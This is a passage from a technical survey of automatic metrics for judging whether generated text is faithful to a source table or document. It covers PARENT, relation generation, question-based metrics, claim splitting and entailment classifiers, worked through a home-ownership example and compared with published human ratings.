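The first step is to estimate, for each *n*-gram *g*, the probability *w*(*g*) that the table entails it. Dhingra and colleagues offer two ways to do this. In the word-overlap version, PARENT-W,

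*w*(*g*) = (number of words of *g* that occur in the table) / *n*

so "18 of women" has a *w* of 2/3. The co-occurrence version, PARENT-C, uses a training set of tables and references to estimate how likely a word is to appear in a text when a given item is in the table. Each word of *g* takes its highest probability over all the items in the table, and *w*(*g*) is the geometric mean of these probabilities. This can give credit to a word that is not in the table but often accompanies something that is. Both versions are crude stand-ins for entailment, and Dhingra and colleagues leave complex inferences from the table to more sophisticated models.

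*Entailed precision* is the share of the output's *n*-grams that count as correct. Let *c*(*g*) be the number of times *g* occurs in the output, and *m*(*g*) the share of those occurrences that the reference can match (if the output has a word twice and the reference once, *m* is 1/2). Then

precision for *n*-grams = Σ *c*(*g*) [*m*(*g*) + (1 − *m*(*g*)) *w*(*g*)] / Σ *c*(*g*)

An *n*-gram in the reference gets full credit, and any other gets *w*(*g*). The overall precision is the geometric mean of the precisions for *n* = 1 to 4.

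PARENT gives full credit for anything in the reference, which is risky when the reference diverges from the table. Dhingra and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm", the band in the Michael Dahlquist example, if the table doesn't mention it. That was a fair assumption for the models of 2019, which had learned only from the dataset. A large language model may well have learned from other text which band Dahlquist played in, and PARENT would then give it credit for a detail that raters should mark as not attributable.

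Recall has two parts. The first measures how much of the reference the output covers, with each *n*-gram weighted by *w*(*g*):

reference recall for *n*-grams = Σ min(count in output, count in reference) × *w*(*g*) / Σ (count in reference) × *w*(*g*)

where both sums run over the *n*-grams of the reference. "Silkworm" has a *w* of 0, so leaving it out costs nothing. The four values again go into a geometric mean.

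The second part measures how much of the table the output covers. For each of the table's *K* records, take the value (such as "December 22 1965") and find the longest run of its words that appears in the output in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then

table recall = (1/*K*) Σ (length of that run) / (length of the value)

A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

recall = (reference recall)^(1 − λ) × (table recall)^λ

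This is another geometric mean, so recall is high only if both parts are. Dhingra and colleagues chose it so that a system could not score well by copying values from the table without forming sentences. They either tune λ on human ratings or, without ratings, set 1 − λ to the table recall of the reference itself. The more of the table the reference covers, the more recall depends on matching the reference rather than the table. Under this rule, λ averages 0.6 on WikiBio and is often 0 on WebNLG, where references often cover every record.

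A geometric mean is 0 if any of its components is 0, so PARENT replaces zero components with 0.00001. The score for one output is the F-score of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If an output has several references, PARENT uses the highest of its scores. A system's score is the average over its outputs.

In the Dahlquist example, PARENT gives 0.84 to the correct text that mentions Seattle and 0.76 to the text that says he was in the Grateful Dead. BLEU and ROUGE rank them in the opposite order. The gap is only 0.08 because most of the text with the false claim is correct.

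PARENT uses references in both precision and recall, so it is not reference-free. Neither is the variant that *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced for its dataset. Annotators highlighted the cells that each sentence should describe, typically 3 in a table of 87. The variant computes table recall over only these cells, because a good output should ignore the rest. Precision and reference recall still use the whole table and the references.

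### PARENT-T and the test sentences

*Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced PARENT-T, a version of PARENT that does not use references. Its *n*-gram precision is the average of the word-overlap *w*(*g*) over the output's *n*-grams, and its recall is table recall alone. The F-score combines the two as in PARENT.

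For the home and land table, the records are the four percentages, so table recall is the share of these numbers that appear in the output. S1 mentions one of the four. Its precision is 0.89 for single words, 0.88 for pairs, 0.90 for triples and 0.92 for sequences of four, with a geometric mean of 0.90. The same calculation for all five sentences gives:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
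| Attributable? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Table F1 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| PARENT-T precision | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| PARENT-T recall | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| PARENT-T | 0.39 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

S3, the sentence with the swapped numbers, ranks first. It ranks above S1 because it mentions two cells and S1 mentions one, although attributability doesn't depend on how many cells a sentence covers. Using precision alone would remove that problem and put S1 first, but S3 would still rank above S2 and S5.

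S2 and S5 score 0 because neither contains a number from the table. Rewording S5 as "40% of men own a home" would raise its score to 0.38 without changing its meaning. S2 also has lower precision than S4, which invents a cause, because most of S2's words ("more than twice as likely as") express the comparison and are not in the table.

Even with the TaTA reference that makes the same claim, the full PARENT gives S2 less than 0.01, because a table recall of 0.00001 lowers the geometric mean. Having an annotator highlight the cells with 18 and 40 would not help either, because S2 contains neither number.

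PARENT-T also drops the recall against the reference that kept PARENT from favouring copied values, and puts nothing in its place. The string "women men 18 40 15 34" gets a perfect score, because all its words are in the table (a precision of 1) and it includes all four of the table's numbers (a recall of 1).

### Why a swap changes nothing

In S3, 40% of women and 18% of men own a home. The correct version is "18% of women and 40% of men own a home." PARENT-T gives both versions the same score, whatever the numbers are.

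Swapping two numbers in a sentence doesn't change the precision for any *n*, or the geometric mean of those precisions, if both numbers are in the table. Each word position has a mark of 1 if its word occurs in the table and 0 if it doesn't. The *w* of an *n*-gram is the average of the marks at its *n* positions, and the precision for each *n* is the average of *w* over all the *n*-grams in the sentence. The precision therefore depends only on the marks, which stay the same because both swapped positions had a 1 before the swap and still have a 1 after it.

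Table recall is also unchanged. Each value in this table is a single number, which contributes 1 if it appears anywhere in the sentence and 0 otherwise, and the two sentences contain the same numbers. Since the two sentences have the same precision and recall, they also have the same F-score.

The argument would fail for recall if the swap broke up the order of the words within a value, as it might with a full name. For Table F1 it holds even then, because Table F1 ignores word order. Both metrics check whether 40 is in the table but not whether it belongs to men. PARENT-C might give the two sentences slightly different scores if one number had a higher co-occurrence probability than the other, but the difference would be unrelated to which sentence is right.

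The full PARENT can score the two sentences differently only through a reference. TaTA's first reference begins "Only 18% of women own a house". The correct sentence shares one more three-word sequence with it ("18 of women") than S3 does, which raises its precision from 0.74 to 0.75 and its full score from 0.06 to 0.16. But each output keeps its best score across the references, and the second reference, about men, gives both sentences 0.34, so they tie again. A tokeniser that treated the percent sign as a word would break the tie, because "18 % of women" would be a four-word match. It is a weakness of the metric that detecting a false statement can depend on how a percent sign is tokenised.

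### The human studies of 2019

Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT on outputs from 16 models for 1,100 WikiBio tables. About 500 crowd workers made 8,800 comparisons between pairs of texts, which the team used to calculate a quality score for each model. They analysed two groups of models separately. One group had four models of different kinds, including a template, and the other had 13 settings of a single neural model, whose outputs were all fluent and differed mainly in how much information they included and how accurate it was. The table gives the system-level Pearson correlations between each metric and the workers' preferences.

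| | Four kinds of model | 13 settings of one model |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| BLEU with the table as an extra reference | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| PARENT-C | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| PARENT-W | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| PARENT-W with λ tuned on the ratings | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Because ROUGE's correlation was negative, a developer who used it to tune the model would have tended to choose worse settings. PARENT's correlation was high and stayed high when the team varied the share of divergent references in the test data. A metric that extracts facts from the output did about as well on the 13 settings but required training a separate extraction model.

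These numbers are weaker evidence about attributability than they seem, because the workers chose the better summary of the table, weighing naturalness and informativeness as well as faithfulness. A metric that measures how much of the table a text covers would naturally do well by that standard, but attributability doesn't depend on coverage.

The correlation of 0.91 also rests on only four models, too few to establish much. Dhingra and colleagues report a margin of 0.03, but they calculated it by resampling the tables, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having so few models. The standard approximation gives a more informative 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.76 over 13 settings.

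The results were much weaker for single outputs. Given two texts about the same table, PARENT-W gave the higher score to the one the worker preferred 59.8% of the time and PARENT-C 60.6%, compared with 55.6% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Only one worker judged each pair, so some of the disagreement must be noise in the judgements, but we can't tell how much without a second judgement. Dhingra and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the subtle differences between most of the texts, and conclude that improving it would require models with more understanding of language.

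They also tested PARENT-W with parts removed. The full metric's average correlation over the two groups was 0.84. It fell to 0.17 without *w*(*g*), when precision counted only matches with the reference and recall gave every reference *n*-gram full weight, and to 0.33 without table recall (λ = 0). Both are below BLEU's average of 0.48, so neither use of the table is enough by itself. Every version used the references, so none of this evidence applies directly to PARENT-T.

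WebNLG provided a test with cleaner references. Each source is a small set of facts, such as the triple "John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio", and people wrote the references specifically to express those facts. The team compared the metrics with existing ratings of nine systems on 223 inputs. On whether a text matched the meaning of the facts, PARENT-C had a correlation of 0.88 and BLEU 0.78, but CIDEr, which, like BLEU, compares the output only with references, reached 0.86. When references are good, comparing the output with the source as well adds little.

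The closest thing to a validation of PARENT-T is a human study in which Wang and colleagues compared five systems for writing biographies. Raters reconstructed the table's facts from 100 texts per system, which gave a human precision and recall for each system. PARENT-T ranks the five systems in the same order as the raters on precision, recall and the combined score. That is encouraging, but three of the five are within 0.4 points of one another on the human combined score, so their order could easily be luck. PARENT, which also uses references, gives the same order on the combined score.

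However, PARENT-T scores differ greatly from human ratings. For the best system, raters put precision at 80%, while PARENT-T precision was 44%, because the metric counts ordinary connecting words that are not in the table against a text. A PARENT-T precision of 44% therefore does not mean that 56% of the text is unfaithful.

### Later results on single outputs

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a metric based on generating and answering questions, reports the segment-level correlations that the 2019 study lacked. Raters judged whether a text correctly represents the meaning of the data, which is closer to attributability than a general preference is.

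| | WebNLG | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| PARENT | 0.64 | 0.10 (not significant) |

The WebNLG correlation is respectable, but it comes from 2,000 texts by ten systems, and pooling systems of different quality can raise a correlation. The WikiBio ratings cover 200 examples and three newer systems that all write almost as fluently as people, and the tables are about ten times as large as WebNLG's. PARENT's scores have almost no relation to the WikiBio ratings, even though the metric was designed for that dataset. The ratings may be part of the reason, since none of the metrics tested had a correlation with them above 0.18.

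*ToTTo* reports another case where PARENT missed a difference that raters saw. Parikh and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one pre-trained on books and the other on books and Wikipedia. On tables with headers unlike those in the training data, the two versions had PARENT scores of 46.7 and 46.8, but raters found 74.2% of the books-only version's outputs faithful and 66.6% of the other's. One such model wrote that a motorcycle season had eight races when there were six. Checking this requires counting rows, and a single wrong word in a long sentence barely changes an overlap score.

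On TaTA, Table F1 had a correlation of 0.05 with the U+A ratings, while its precision had 0.02 and its recall 0.06. If half the outputs were failures, a correlation of 0.05 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.53 under the normal model used earlier, barely better than guessing. TaTA is a hard test for overlap because about three quarters of the sentences that raters accepted involve comparing or reasoning over several cells, as S2 does. The weaker models also often combined the table's words into nonsense, such as women who are "twice as likely to be fed the first birth", and such sentences can still share many words with the table.

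Gehrmann and colleagues give no segment-level figure for PARENT because, they say, it gives only aggregate scores for a whole test set. They add that it did similarly poorly at the system level. But Dhingra and colleagues define PARENT for each output and then average the scores, and Rebuffel and colleagues correlated the individual scores with ratings, so the limitation was presumably in the software that the TaTA team used. The system-level finding is also weak evidence, because raters had judged only three models and the references. How well PARENT identifies the attributable sentences in TaTA is therefore still unknown, although the near-zero scores for S2 and S5 give little reason to expect that it does this well.

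### PARENT in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PARENT, mostly on older datasets that come with references, and usually alongside other measures. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) trained language models to prefer faithful text. They reported PARENT recall as a "faithfulness proxy" on four datasets, together with entailment scores and GPT-4's preferences. This score appears to be table recall alone, because they describe it as a comparison with the table and report it even for ToTTo's test set, for which they had no references.

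PARENT recall is an odd measure of faithfulness, because an output that repeats every cell and then adds an invented award has perfect table recall. Still, it often changed in the same direction as the other measures. On ToTTo it rose from 80.6 to 86.1 for one model, and people who compared 125 pairs of outputs preferred the new version in 40% of cases and the old one in 15%. But for a larger model on restaurant descriptions, PARENT recall rose from 86.4 to 87.4 while the entailment score fell from 93.4 to 91.6.

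Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, computed PARENT for each output on WebNLG and on DART, a larger collection of the same type. T5, an older model fine-tuned on each dataset, scored higher than the recent prompted models, for instance 0.69 against 0.65 for GPT-5 mini on one benchmark. But a language-model judge that compared the outputs with the source facts found fewer contradictions and omissions in the prompted models' texts. Human annotators labelled 220 outputs and found faithfulness problems in similar shares of the texts from T5 and from a prompted model, though T5 more often garbled or omitted facts and the prompted model more often added to them. So T5's lead on PARENT does not reflect greater faithfulness. T5 probably scores higher because fine-tuning teaches a model to word things as the references do, and PARENT gives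 full credit for that.

Other recent work does not use PARENT. *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025) reports BLEU, ROUGE and several other reference-based metrics for its table descriptions, but not PARENT. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from recent Wikipedia tables so that models cannot have memorised them. The benchmark has no references, so PARENT cannot be used. The two trained table-checking models that *FreshTab* used instead of word overlap correlated only weakly with human judgements (0.12 and 0.11).

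*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) uses ToTTo, where PARENT has long been standard, but checks outputs against the table with an entailment model. In a manual check of 30 outputs from one of the study's fine-tuned models, 40% replaced one entity with another while staying on topic. If the replacement comes from elsewhere in the same table, this is the error in S3, which word overlap with the table cannot detect.

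*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) moves further from word overlap. A language model translates each generated sentence into a short Python function, which then runs on the table. For S2, the function would divide 40 by 18 and test whether the result is above 2. For S3, it would look up the women's figure and find 18 instead of 40. If the model mistranslates a sentence, the function will still return a definite result, but for a different claim.

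## Checking by extracted facts and by questions

Word overlap misses the swapped percentages in S3 because it doesn't account for which number belongs to which group. A metric can capture these pairings if it turns the output into separate facts and checks each one. Researchers have done this by extracting records from the output, generating questions about it, or splitting it into short claims.

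### Relation generation

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, introduced *relation generation* for reports on basketball games, which systems write from tables of about 628 records each. A record consists of an entity, a type and a value, such as "Russell Westbrook, points, 50". An extraction model finds the names and numbers in each sentence of the output and pairs every name with every number. For each pair it predicts either a type of record or that the two are unrelated. Then

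relation generation = (extracted records that are in the table) / (all extracted records)

where each distinct record counts once.

The extractor learns from existing tables and reports, without hand-labelled examples. If a name and a number in the same sentence also occur together in a record, that record's type serves as the label. On new reports, the extractor's predictions were over 90% accurate, but it recovered only about 60% of the relations. *Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling* (2019) reports similar figures for baseball, with 83% precision and 67% recall.

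An extractor trained on tables like the home and land table should produce "women, own a home, 40" and "men, own a home, 18" from S3. Neither record is in the table, so S3 scores 0, while S1 scores 1. But S3 also contains "women" and "18", a pair that matches the table, so the extractor has to use the sentence's grammar to avoid pairing them.

S2 ("more than twice as likely") contains no number from which to build a record, so its score is 0 divided by 0. S4 gets the same score, so the metric cannot distinguish S2's correct comparison from S4's invented cause. S5 passes only if the extractor converts "two in five" to 40.

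Wikipedia infoboxes don't all have the same columns, as basketball tables do, so for WikiBio Dhingra and colleagues trained a network to rewrite a whole text as a list of attributes and values. Judged by exact matches with the real tables, the extractor had a precision of 0.43, a recall of 0.31 and an F-score of only 0.35. Yet a variant of relation generation that used this extractor had an average system-level correlation of 0.76 with the crowd workers' preferences. This variant is an F-score, so it also rewards outputs that cover more of the table.

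The extractor's F-score understates its accuracy. For example, the reference for Michael Dahlquist does not say where he was born or died, so even a perfect reader could not recover those cells from it. Averaging over many texts also removes much of the noise, but for single pairs of texts, the metric agreed with the workers only 58.8% of the time.

The 0.76 correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. For 4 of the 13 settings of the main model, Dhingra and colleagues had used the same extractor to choose among candidate outputs, so the metric was not independent of the texts it scored. Precision alone, the part relevant to attributability, had an average correlation of 0.70.

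A more direct test is whether relation generation finds the errors that people find. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020), three annotators marked 418 errors in 21 basketball reports. An extended version of the metric found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. It cannot report other kinds of error, so it found about a quarter of all the errors. Earlier papers had reported relation generation scores above 90%, yet the basketball reports averaged 15 to 21 errors each, depending on the system that generated them.

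Some missed errors involved facts that a reader must compute. In one report, the Raptors outscored the Heat 64–52 in the first half, but the table gave points only by quarter. S2 requires the same kind of computation. However, the annotators marked what was false in the real world rather than what the table failed to support, so the figures concern factuality rather than attributability. For example, a correct guess about a team's next game did not count as an error.

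Other automatic methods of the time had similar trouble. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) describes a competition to find 622 errors in 30 basketball reports. One entry extracted claims, worked out which data each claim referred to and queried the table. It found 8% of the errors. The best automatic entry used rules to write true sentences from the table, then used a language model to compare them with the reports. It found 69%. There were 84 errors that no automatic entry found, and 26 of these were comparisons, such as a claim that one team outscored another 28–28.

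### QuestEval and Data-QuestEval

Questions can cover facts that do not fit a fixed set of record types. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, use them to check summaries as follows:

1. Select the names and nouns in the summary as expected answers.
2. Have a question model write a question for each one.
3. Discard any question that an answering model cannot answer correctly from the summary itself.
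4. Have the answering model answer the remaining questions from the article, with "unanswerable" as an option.
5. Measure how many words each answer shares with the expected one, as an F1 score.

QuestEval defines a summary's precision as the average F1 over all questions. For recall, it generates questions from the article and tries to answer them from the summary, giving more weight to important questions. It then combines precision and recall into an F-score.

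In QuestEval, only precision bears on attributability. On SummEval, precision alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings of consistency with the article, compared with 0.42 for the full score and 0.31 for recall. Pooling SummEval's 16 systems may have raised these figures, but precision also had a correlation of 0.33 on 239 summaries from a single model. QuestEval is still in use, for instance in *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation pipeline for less-resourced languages.

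To apply the method to tables, Rebuffel and colleagues needed models that could write and answer questions about a table, and there was little training data for this. For Data-QuestEval they created their own:

1. Train an ordinary question model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about text passages.
2. Use it to write questions and answers about the references in a table dataset.
3. Pair these questions and answers with the tables that the references describe.
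4. Train new question and answering models on the pairs, with each table written out as a line of text.

The questions come from references, so a divergent reference can corrupt the training data. For example, the Dahlquist reference could lead to a question about his band whose answer, "Silkworm", is not in the table. Training on such pairs would teach the answering model to guess when it should return "unanswerable".

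Data-QuestEval also compares answers using BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meaning, instead of word overlap. A table may list "Place of birth: France" where a text has "French", and word overlap would treat these as different answers. In one example from Rebuffel and colleagues, the source says that James Craig Watson discovered the asteroid 101 Helena. For a correct output, the question "Who discovered 101 helena?" gets the answer "james craig watson" from the source and scores 1. A garbled output leads to the question "Where did james patson die?", which has no answer in the source and scores 0.

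The table sets Data-QuestEval's segment-level Pearson correlations beside PARENT's, for the same ratings of meaning.

| | WebNLG | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| PARENT | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| QuestEval, comparing output with reference | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Data-QuestEval | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Data-QuestEval trained on E2E | 0.72 | 0.16 |

Data-QuestEval did best on both datasets without using a reference at evaluation time. Training it on E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, only slightly lowered its correlation with human ratings on WebNLG. On WikiBio the correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant, but a drop that small could be chance. The larger problem is that even 0.18 is very low, since at that correlation the scores account for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings.

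Data-QuestEval should catch the error in S3. A natural question is "What percentage of women own a home?", and the answer is 40 in S3 but 18 in the table. BERTScore may still give the wrong number some credit, since 40 and 18 appear in similar contexts.

S2 might lead to the question "Who is more than twice as likely as women to own a home?" The answering model could reply "men" because men are the only other group in the table. It could make the same guess about a false sentence with "women" and "men" swapped, so a pass would not show that it had compared 40 with 18. For S4, a question about the cause should be unanswerable, which would lower the score. For S5, the expected answer "two in five" shares no words with "40", and its credit depends on BERTScore.

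### Splitting a text into claims

FActScore, a metric from 2023, checks statements instead of answers. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, a model splits the output into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against a knowledge source. The score is the share of statements the source supports. This method treats all statements as equally important and assumes that whether a statement has support is never open to dispute.

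Several later metrics change parts of this procedure. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops irrelevant claims and checks the rest with Google searches. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and hypothetical statements. FaStFact has a language model judge the claims it is most confident about before looking for evidence.

Language models now split text into claims much more reliably than the WikiBio extractor did in 2019. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from 15 texts, in which only one claim misrepresented its text and three were missing. However, results still depend on how the splitting is done. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that splitting sentence by sentence worked better than splitting a whole response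 at once, and that it also helped to make the sentences self-contained in a separate step first.

S3 splits into "40% of women own a home" and "18% of men own a home", and the table contradicts both. S2 and S5 are already single claims, so splitting doesn't help, and the checking model still has to do the arithmetic. S4 splits into a supported claim and an unsupported one, so it scores 0.5, although raters would reject the whole sentence. To follow the raters' rule, a metric would have to pass an output only when every claim is supported.

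### The source or outside knowledge

FActScore and similar metrics usually check claims against Wikipedia or the web, so they measure factuality. This can reverse the verdicts on the test sentences. S4 might pass if a web page attributes differences in land ownership to inheritance law. S1 might fail because it names no country, so a search could return figures from a different survey.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of evidence can matter. They scored human summaries and those of five recent language models with FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact. A claim could pass if either the source or the web supported it. The human summaries scored higher on average with all four methods. These four results are less independent than they seem, because the same language model, GPT-5.4, split and checked the claims each time.

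They then repeated the scoring without web searches. The table gives the average over the four methods.

| Dataset | Kind of source | Human summaries | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese novels | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| SciNews | research papers | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DiverseSumm | sets of news articles | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| VISTA | conference talks | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| EurLexSum | EU legal texts | 0.85 | 0.79 |

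On SciNews, the human-written summaries now scored below those of all five models. These summaries explain research to general readers, and their writers often add background that the paper leaves out. The human scores recovered when web evidence was included, which suggests that much of the added background was true. But background that isn't in the paper should still count against a summary's attributability, so scores that use web evidence cannot show which summaries are more attributable.

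The source-only scores measure the right thing, but they do not clearly agree with human judgements. On 24 SciNews papers, raters scored the human summaries 0.37 points above the models' average for faithfulness on a five-point scale, whereas the source-only scores ranked the human summaries below the models'. The raters may have accepted accurate background that the AIS rules would exclude, or the automatic checks may have missed support that was in the paper, but in either case a source-only score can't simply replace these ratings.

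In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity to evidence in VeriScore. When they checked claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. Outputs without any claims caused another problem, much as S2 does for relation generation. One model often gave one-word answers, and its precision on a set of general questions was 0.10 if answers without claims counted as 0, but 0.78 if they were left out.

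### Finding the faulty part

Unlike a PARENT score of 0.5, a low score from any of these methods comes with a list of failed records, questions or claims that a developer can investigate. For S3, the developer would see "women, own a home, 40" and could look up the cell.

But the models that produce the list can make mistakes. If an extractor overlooks a false statement, nothing checks it, and if it misreads a true one, a correct output loses credit. Even with a recent language model, the results can vary from run to run. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. They also had two people label 300 claims. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

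Question-based metrics are worse at locating errors. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested QuestEval and a similar metric, QAFactEval, on news summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. Both located errors less well than a simple check of whether each word appeared in the article. That check is a weak baseline, since it would find nothing wrong with S3.

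The main cause was that questions about correct parts of a summary often repeated its errors. One summary correctly mentioned collecting matchbox labels but added "for the past 15 years", which the article did not support. The question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" has no answer in the article, so the metric marks "matchbox labels" as wrong. The summary still gets a low score overall, so a metric can be useful for scoring whole summaries even when it marks the wrong words. The same problem could occur with S4, since a question about who owns less land may include the unsupported cause.

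Better question models would not solve this. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, and the metric located errors no better with these questions. Long questions repeated more of the summary's errors, while short ones could be ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" is clear from a summary that names only Cambridgeshire, but the article also mentions rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. The longest questions contained almost the whole summary sentence, so answering them came close to testing whether the article entails it. Kamoi and colleagues therefore recommend testing entailment directly.

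## Entailment classifiers and FactKB

One text entails another if a reader can reasonably infer the second from the first, which is close to the "according to" test for a source and an output. In natural language inference (NLI), a model takes a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, contradiction and *neutral*, the label for a hypothesis that the premise neither supports nor rules out. When such a model is used as a metric, the source is the premise, the output is the hypothesis, and the probability of entailment is the score.

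A good model should give S1 a high score. It should label S3 a contradiction because the percentages are swapped, and S4 neutral because it adds a remark about inheritance law. Contradictions correspond to intrinsic errors and neutral labels to extrinsic ones, but most metrics don't distinguish them because raters reject both. To score S2 and S5 correctly, the model has to work out that 40 is more than twice 18 and that two in five is 40%.

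### Training on manufactured errors

The first attempts to use ready-made NLI models failed. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) labelled 503 sentences from machine-written news summaries and tested a model trained on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. NLI datasets pair short single sentences, but checking a summary can require a whole article.

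There was no large collection of labelled summaries to train on, so the team manufactured one from news articles. A sentence copied from an article is supported by construction, and so, near enough, is a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back. To get unsupported sentences, they applied four rules:

- negate a verb ("Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted")
- change a pronoun ("his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife")
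- replace a name with another name from the article
- replace a number with another number from the article

They also dropped or repeated random words in some sentences to make the model more robust to clumsy writing. The resulting metric, FactCC, takes the whole article and one summary sentence as input. It reached 74.2% on the same 503 sentences.

S3 contains the kind of error that the number rule produces, but none of the four rules adds a new claim, so FactCC's training includes nothing like S4. The training also covers only one type of article and summary. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports that FactCC's balanced accuracy was 75.9% on its own test data but only 57.6% on XSumFaith. The summaries in XSumFaith are single sentences that heavily reword BBC articles, whereas summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles copy much more.

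### Long sources

Laban and colleagues had a different remedy, which was to give the NLI model the short texts it was used to. In their example, a three-sentence summary of a four-sentence document ends with an unsupported sentence. An NLI model that reads both texts whole gives a 0.91 probability of entailment. Pairing every document sentence with every summary sentence gives these probabilities instead:

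| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

If *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, the simpler version of SummaC computes

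score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

which is 0.67 here. Without the third sentence it would be 0.985. Because of the averaging, one bad sentence in a long summary costs little. Taking the lowest of the three values, 0.04, would be closer to the raters' rule.

One mistaken probability can change the maximum, so the second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the probabilities for a summary sentence. It sorts them into 50 equal bins and learns a weight for each bin from 10,000 of FactCC's manufactured examples. On six datasets of rated news summaries, with a cut-off tuned separately for each, its balanced accuracy averaged 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version, 69.4% for QuestEval and 62.8% for FactCC. SummaC also processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval.

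Only some NLI models need short inputs. For a model trained on MNLI, going from whole texts to sentence pairs raised the simpler version's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. A model also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims paired with slightly different versions of the evidence, scored 72.1% with either input, so better training data seems to have helped about as much as splitting the texts.

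Splitting the source into sentences can miss support that is spread across several of them. If a program wrote the home and land table as four sentences, one per cell, no single sentence would entail S2, which compares two cells. Laban and colleagues raise the same concern about summary sentences that fuse several source sentences, and Kryściński and colleagues had earlier decided against comparing sentence pairs for this reason.

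SummaC is still a common baseline, for example in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024). *PlainQAFact* (2025) tested it on three sets of biomedical summaries for general readers and found Pearson correlations with human labels of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.43. The corresponding AUCs were 0.68, 0.83 and 0.74. The second set has the highest AUC but not the highest correlation. One label being much more common in that set could explain this, though the interval around its AUC is wide (0.70 to 0.93).

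Other metrics check units smaller than a sentence. DAE tests each grammatical link between two words of the summary and rejects the summary if any link fails, as a rater would. Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *FactGraph* that on XSum summaries in which people had marked the faulty words, DAE had a balanced accuracy of 78.7%, against 65.6% for a similar model trained on whole-sentence labels. Their own metric, FactGraph, converts the article and summary into graphs of who did what to whom, and a version that judges single links in the graph reached 81.1%. DAE had trouble with rewording. It rejected a correct statement that police had appealed for help in tracing a missing woman, because the article worded this very differently.

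### Checking tables in both directions

NLI models take sentences as input, so tabular data must first be converted to text. Dušek and Kasner (2020) use templates to turn each fact into a sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub", and then run an off-the-shelf NLI model in both directions (*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*). With the output as premise and each fact as hypothesis, a lack of entailment means that the output omits the fact. With all the facts together as premise and the output as hypothesis, it means that the output adds something not in the facts.

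In their example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is by the riverside, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The output entails the riverside fact with a probability of 0.97 and the pub fact with a probability of 0.04, so the output is missing the pub fact. The facts entail the output with a probability of 0.11, because neither fact is about children. The confidence score for an output is the lowest of these probabilities, which here is 0.04.

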